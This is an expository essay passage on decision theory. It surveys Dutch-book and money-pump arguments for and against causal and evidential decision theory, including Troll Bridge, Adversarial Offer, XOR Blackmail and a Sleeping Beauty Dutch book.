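Appel made partial progress in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), about an agent that chooses among several models of how its actions affect the world. The agent rejects a model if the gap between its causal and evidential expectations, multiplied by the probability of choosing that model, is too large. The same kind of product determines the price of Demski's bet B. Appel proved that the agent's average shortfall relative to an agent that acts on the true model goes to zero. But his proof assumes that the true model passes the test and that the agent learns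 the relevant utilities, so it does not show that learning alone would eliminate the gap between the two expectations.

### Learning without counterfactuals

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) started from actual rewards instead. Their agent makes a long series of decisions and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1, for each. It considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. To be rational in their sense, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also have good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. This requires following the hypothesis's recommendations often enough for the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards to grow without limit.

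They show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

The main guarantee is that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit and learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It also handles a choice much like Demski's unfair game of matching pennies. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, so the agent always gets 0 by taking it and learns to take the 1/2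 instead. For options whose payoffs it cannot predict, such as bets on remote digits of π, it learns to do at least as well as their average payoff.

These theorems do not settle the convergence conjecture. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately define rewards only for the options the agent takes, so there are no causal expectations for the other options to converge. They prove that a bounded agent can learn to choose well without such expectations, and in simple cases like Newcomb's problem it generally chooses what EDT recommends. They leave open whether one can strengthen their standard to also give the kind of coherence that logical induction provides.

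### Troll Bridge

Demski decided against calculating only the evidential expectation and forgetting about counterfactuals, although this seems simplest if the causal and evidential expectations should agree. His reason was a problem that he described in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10.

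In the version for an evidential agent, the agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove. It also follows a chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

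The agent can then prove that crossing would be a disaster. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a system of logic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Let X be the statement "if I cross, my utility is −10". The agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that X is provable, and that I cross.
2. Since I trust proofs, I must either expect −10 from crossing or give crossing probability 0.
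3. Staying is worth 0, so I would not have crossed for its expected utility. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and my utility is −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing leads to −10, so it stays. Its estimate of how likely its logic is to be faulty makes no difference. It would still refuse if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a util. Yet if it crossed because it expected a good result, it would get 10.

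A reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent should not cross if crossing shows that its logic is faulty. Demski compared this to a chess player who rejects a move because only a crazy person would make it. The player has to work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is crazy. Otherwise, they might avoid a good move only because they always avoid it.

Experience does not necessarily help either. According to Demski, an agent that uses logical induction and explores might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. He left out the details of that argument. Appel reported in *Passing Troll Bridge* that some versions of logical induction might get across. Demski thought this escape was unprincipled because it relies on the agent following logic loosely, and an agent that followed logic more closely would do worse.

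### Why Demski kept counterfactuals

Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in Demski's broad sense. Demski was sceptical for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he explained why he had changed his mind. Probability theory requires beliefs to be consistent with one another but does not determine which are correct, and he now thought that a theory of counterfactuals could work the same way. His betting argument supplies one of the requirements, that counterfactual expectations match evidential ones.

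Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying, both causally and evidentially, and decides by its causal expectations. Since the two kinds of expectation are equal, nobody can exploit a difference between them. Now imagine that the agent proves that crossing leads to −10. Its evidential expectation for crossing has to fall, but its causal expectation can stay at 10, so it might still cross because crossing looks good. It no longer follows that the agent crossed for a dumb reason, so the proof fails at step 3. Since the agent never finds such a proof, its evidential expectation also stays at 10, and the two expectations differ only in the imagined case where it has found one. The troll could instead punish any agent whose expectations differ in that case, but then it would punish every agent that does not decide by EDT. Since EDT agents do not cross, no agent could cross safely,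 and staying would no longer be a mistake.

It is hard to explain why the expectations should agree if the agent does not calculate one from the other. Demski considered a permissive theory, close to one that Eisenstat had favoured, that mainly requires that supposing what actually happens gives the actual result. He tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. The agent might believe that the large box's contents are fixed whatever it does, or that they depend on its choice. If it thinks itself equally likely to take one box or both, its values are as follows.

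| Belief about the large box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Contents fixed, before choosing | $5 | $6 |
| Contents depend on choice, before choosing | $10 | $1 |
| Contents fixed, after taking one box | $10 | $11 |
| Contents depend on choice, after taking one box | $10 | $1 |

When the agent takes one box and finds $10, it learns what that choice pays. But if it believes the contents were fixed, it concludes that taking both would have paid $11, and it can never check. Traders in a logical inductor who bet that taking both boxes would have paid $1 probably lose their money, even though they were right about how the predictor works. Demski noted that this result still needed checking. If it is right, experience alone will not make causal expectations converge to evidential ones, and the theory needs further constraints.

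One possible constraint is that the bookmaker refunds a bet if the agent does not take the action it concerns. But ordinary conditional probabilities are affected by proofs about what an action implies, which leads back to the failure at Troll Bridge. Demski wanted a kind of conditional bet that such proofs do not affect, and wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". He reported that Eisenstat had by then come to accept the betting argument.

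Demski also hoped to show that agents with constrained counterfactuals would be less inclined to redesign themselves than agents with permissive ones. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of under what conditions agents keep their properties over time. They sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

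People were still discussing the problem of counterfactuals in early 2026. A LessWrong user commenting on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* posted an AI-compiled survey that still gave Demski's 2021 admission as his position. The comments also mention a newer proposal called MUPI, in which an agent is uncertain which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs about its policy and the world together, so it does not need logical counterfactuals.

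## Paying to avoid one's own choice, and whether evidential decision theory does better

An agent that foresees how Demski's 2020 bets end may escape them. If it knows that it will sell B back for half of what it paid, it has a good reason not to buy B. Oesterheld and Conitzer faced the same difficulty and found a way around it. They start from a single decision in which a causal agent expects to make money but an onlooker expects it to lose money.

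### Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is 75 percent likely to be right.

Let p0, p1 and p2 be the buyer's credences that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Each box is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so

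P(box 1 is full) = p0 + p2

P(box 2 is full) = p0 + p1

These probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the $3. A causal agent treats the contents as settled and values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so he buys. But whichever box he buys, there is a 75 percent chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. Conditional on buying it, the box is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An evidential agent uses this figure and buys nothing, while the causal agent accepts it only after he has paid.

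A causal theorist could object that this is only an expected loss, and that the dispute is about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday, and he foresees that he will buy a box. He treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event, so he expects it to cost him $0.25, and he pays the $0.20. He has lost money for certain, when he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

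An evidential agent who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the problem comes from Tuesday's choice. The seller doesn't need inside information, because an outside predictor can fill the boxes and the seller never has to look in them.

### Repairing Demski's bets

Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a simpler design, in which the seller lets the buyer return the box for a small fee. They saw that a buyer who expects to return a box may not buy one. Demski's 2020 bets have the same flaw if the bookmaker buys B back only from an agent that owns it. In the Damascus example, the agent buys B for 0.2 and sells it for 0.1. If it foresees the sale, it refuses to buy B, because the two trades together would lose 0.1 for certain.

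The bets work again if the later offer is unconditional, as it was in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. Suppose the bookmaker will offer to buy B for 0.1 during the decision, whether or not the agent already owns it. An agent that doesn't own B can still sell it by promising to pay the bookmaker whatever B would have paid. It will accept the offer because it values B at 0 during the decision. But before the decision it values B at 0.25, so it can foresee that the sale will be a bad deal.

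| Choice before the decision | What the agent expects overall |
|---|---|
| Buy B for 0.2, then sell it for 0.1 | −0.10, for certain |
| Decline B, then sell it for 0.1 anyway | 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, on average |

So the agent buys B and takes the certain loss. In general, buying is better than declining by B's advance value minus 2d, and the bookmaker chose d to make that difference positive. The repair therefore works wherever the original proof does, provided the agent cannot bind itself to refuse the later offer. It does not address the other worry, that owning B might change what the agent does.

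The repaired bets also have the same structure as the opt-out. The agent pays 0.10 to protect itself from a later choice that it expects to cost 0.15, much as the buyer pays $0.20 to avoid one that he expects to cost $0.25.

### Can a causal theorist avoid the loss?

The seller needs very little accuracy, which undercuts the defence that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough to set this up. A seller who is right 51 percent of the time can put $2.02 in the box instead of $3. The causal agent still values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box he buys holds only about $0.99 on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

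If the buyer tossed a coin that the seller cannot predict, he would have an even chance of picking the full box and would make money on average. But orthodox CDT never requires him to toss a coin, since he is at best indifferent between tossing it and choosing a box himself. And if the seller can see him toss it, she can respond by emptying both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so the causal agent would go back to choosing a box himself.

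Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices*, much as he did to Psycho Insurance, that the buyer's credences should change during deliberation. An option must be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best at the moment of choice, and none of the three options is. Once the buyer settles on a box, the other looks better, and once he settles on buying nothing, both boxes look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. He also does better than an evidential agent, who gets nothing.

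If the predictor can foresee the agent's wavering, no state of mind is stable. Schwarz finds buying nothing intuitively better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who thought that rationality doesn't settle the choice. A buyer who expects to take a box anyway should then pay on Monday to avoid choosing, and Schwarz is not sure how bad that would be. His reply protects agents whose wavering is unpredictable, but not the program whose code the seller has read.

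Looking for stable options can also lead to strange advice. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, describes three boxes filled by a predictor. Box A holds $100 if the predictor expected A, $150 if it expected B and nothing if it expected C. Box B holds $140, $90 and nothing in the same three cases. Box C holds $1 if the predictor expected C, and nothing otherwise. Only C is ratifiable, but taking it would be absurd. Schwarz could recommend staying undecided between A and B, but that again works only if the predictor doesn't foresee which box the agent ends up taking.

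Aversion to risk might also explain why buying nothing seems right. Solomon (2025) makes this case in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* for a close relative of Adversarial Offer that includes a safe envelope containing $40. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts from the worst outcome of an option and gives reduced weight to the chance of something better. If the weight is the square of the probability, a box in Adversarial Offer is worth −$1 + $3 × p², where p is the chance that it is full. A buyer who is sure the seller predicted a purchase, but has no idea which box, has p = 0.5 for each box, so he values each at −$0.25 and declines.

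But if he becomes sure that he will decline, he thinks it 75 percent likely that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes. If he splits the remaining 25 percent evenly, p rises to 0.875 and each box looks worth about $1.30. So this degree of risk aversion does not make declining a stable choice. Solomon accepts a similar limit in his own example, where even a risk-averse agent will prefer a box if it is confident enough that the predictor expected it to take the envelope.

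Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two larger changes to CDT. In one, the agent follows on Tuesday the policy that it would have committed to on Monday. Declining both offers is better than paying to opt out, so this agent does not pay. But the prediction was already made on Sunday, so by causal reasoning the best policy is still to buy a box. The agent avoids a certain loss of $0.20 but takes an average loss of $0.25. The change also makes trivial earlier decisions matter. In Newcomb's problem, the agent will take one box if it had to decide whether to eat a peppermint before the predictor studied the agent, because it would have committed to taking one box when it made that decision. Without that earlier decision, it may take both boxes.

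The other change is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. He considers several probability distributions, including, for each box, one in which that box is probably empty, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is the most promising of the repairs, because it works in the single decision and against a seller who can predict the buyer perfectly. However, he has to give up a principle that expected utility maximisers obey, which is that one of any two complementary bets is always worth taking.

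### Do losses spread over time matter?

A causal theorist can also accept the loss and deny that it shows anything. Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) sets out to rebut money pumps and Dutch books whose bets come at different times. Dmitri Gallow takes a similar view of the case above in which an agent pays $60 to swap boxes, comparing the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people who ruin a shared resource. Schwarz rejects the comparison because both selves want only to maximise the same total payoff, and people who all care only about the total good never ruin a shared resource in this way. He thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem, since the predictor puts worse contents in the boxes of causal agents.

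Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that some dynamic inconsistency is harmless. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies a causal agent, the agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, but afterwards it takes both. This change is easy to justify, because the commitment could affect the prediction only beforehand. That justification doesn't apply to the opt-out case, where the prediction was made before both Monday's and Tuesday's decisions and the buyer learns nothing new between them. Even someone who ignores all sequences of decisions has to explain why a causal agent buys a box on Tuesday.

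### Evidential agents also pay to bind themselves

Evidential decision theory is dynamically inconsistent too. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent that hasn't yet looked would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this as easy to defend as the causal agent's change of mind.

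Evidential decision theory's failure in XOR Blackmail is harder to excuse. A homeowner fears termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether she has them, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if either she has termites or she will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is strong evidence that she has no termites. But she has termites just as often as someone who would refuse, and the only financial effect of her willingness to pay is that she gets the letter and loses $1,000 when she has no termites.

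If the chance of termites is 1 percent, she expects in advance to lose $990 this way. She would therefore pay the predictor $900 never to write, a certain loss that someone who would ignore the letter has no need to take. So the opt-out design works against EDT as well. An evidential theorist can reply that this case is different because the letter gives her new information and the sender knows about the termites when she does not.

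In 2008, Frank Arntzenius gave an example about betting on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 percent of the time. Before each game, Mary must bet on one of the teams, and a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

| Mary's bet | Red Sox win | Yankees win |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sox | +2 | −1 |
| Yankees | −2 | +1 |

If the predictor says she will win, the Red Sox bet pays 2 and the Yankees bet pays 1. If it says she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs 1 and the Yankees bet costs 2. An evidential agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 0.7 per game, while a causal agent always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 0.7.

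Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied that the long-run average is irrelevant once Mary has heard the prediction. If she knows she will win, betting on the Red Sox pays more, and if she knows she will lose, it costs less. The agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem has no such information, so can still appeal to the average. This is a reasonable defence of each bet, but it leaves the awkward consequence that an evidential Mary would pay up to 1.4 per game beforehand not to hear the prediction.

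Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a game to which this reply does not apply so easily. An agent sees how a coin lands and says "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted the agent's whole strategy then guesses the coin. On heads, any sensible agent says "up" and gets 400 if the demon guesses wrong and 40 otherwise. On tails, an evidential agent says "down", which is worth 44 to it, against 34 for "up". But giving a different answer on tails lets the demon work out how the coin landed, so the agent never gets the 400 and averages 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" both times and averages 127.

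Weatherson does not take this as evidence against EDT. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the evidential agent would do better, yet the size of that prize doesn't affect the choice under either theory when the coin lands tails. He concludes that evidential theorists should stop citing their higher average winnings in Newcomb's problem.

### Demski's defence of EDT, and Sleeping Beauty

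Demski acknowledged in 2019 that both theories are dynamically inconsistent, but thought that only CDT was open to his kind of Dutch book. In 2020 he argued that EDT is dynamically consistent whenever payoffs depend only on the actions an agent actually takes, not on its policy (what it would have done in other situations).

Demski's argument represents the agent's possible observations and actions as a tree. It assumes that an action affects payoffs only on the branch where the agent takes it. When the agent looks ahead, it therefore values a later action at what the action will be worth when the time comes, multiplied by the probability of getting there. Multiplying by that probability cannot change which action is best. The assumption excludes transparent Newcomb and XOR Blackmail, where what the agent sees depends on how it would respond. It also excludes Mary's bets and Weatherson's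 game. It does not exclude the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which a causal agent would pay to bind itself and an evidential agent would not. Demski added that he knew of no similar example for EDT.

Conitzer (2015) had already published a Dutch book against EDT in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. It uses a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory in between. Halfers hold that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/2, and thirders say 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers, but it fails if the halfer follows EDT, because she takes her choice as evidence that she makes the same one at her other awakening. Rachael Briggs proved that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both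 safe from Dutch books, assuming that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

Conitzer removed that assumption. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

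| Bet | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday's bet | no offer | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 1 on average, so Beauty accepts it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. This rules out black followed by grey and leaves three equally likely sequences: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. So there is a 2/3 chance that Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. Halfers and thirders agree on this. A causal agent values the bet at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses. An evidential agent reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would accept in a black one too, since nothing relevant distinguishes them. She expects to win 9 twice or lose 24 once:

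2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

She accepts, and does the same in a black room, so she loses 2 for certain. Being in a white room rules out the sequence in which she would lose the black-room bet, so she mistakenly counts only the black-room bets she would win.

She loses even if she foresees the later bets. On Sunday she can predict that they will cost her 3 on average, and buying the first bet reduces this to a certain loss of 2. The bookmaker needs no information that she lacks, since he could sleep and forget along with her. She could avoid the loss by not treating her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer answers that this would be unreasonable if, for example, a brain scan had shown her that room colour doesn't influence her decisions.

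Conitzer's case meets Demski's stated condition, because there is no predictor and the payoffs depend only on the coins and the bets that Beauty actually accepts. But Demski's argument also depends on the agent knowing which point of the tree it has reached, and Beauty does not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If she remembered Monday, the Dutch book would fail. On waking in a white room on Monday, she would think grey and black equally likely for Tuesday, value the bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 at best, and refuse it. So Demski's claim needs the further condition that the agent forgets nothing relevant.

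Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two psychological twins who share a bank account wake in separate rooms. The twins accept the same bets and jointly lose money, but Demski's claim is about a single agent over time. Conitzer thought it less clear that a joint loss by two agents is irrational.

Causal agents can also be Dutch-booked in problems of this kind. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing against Hitchcock's book by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a book against causal thirders in a generalised version of the problem. Hitchcock's book already works against causal halfers, so the two books together threaten CDT whichever credence Beauty adopts. The paper blames CDT for letting an agent's choice depend on the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible,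 which is close to Demski's complaint about the unfair game of matching pennies.
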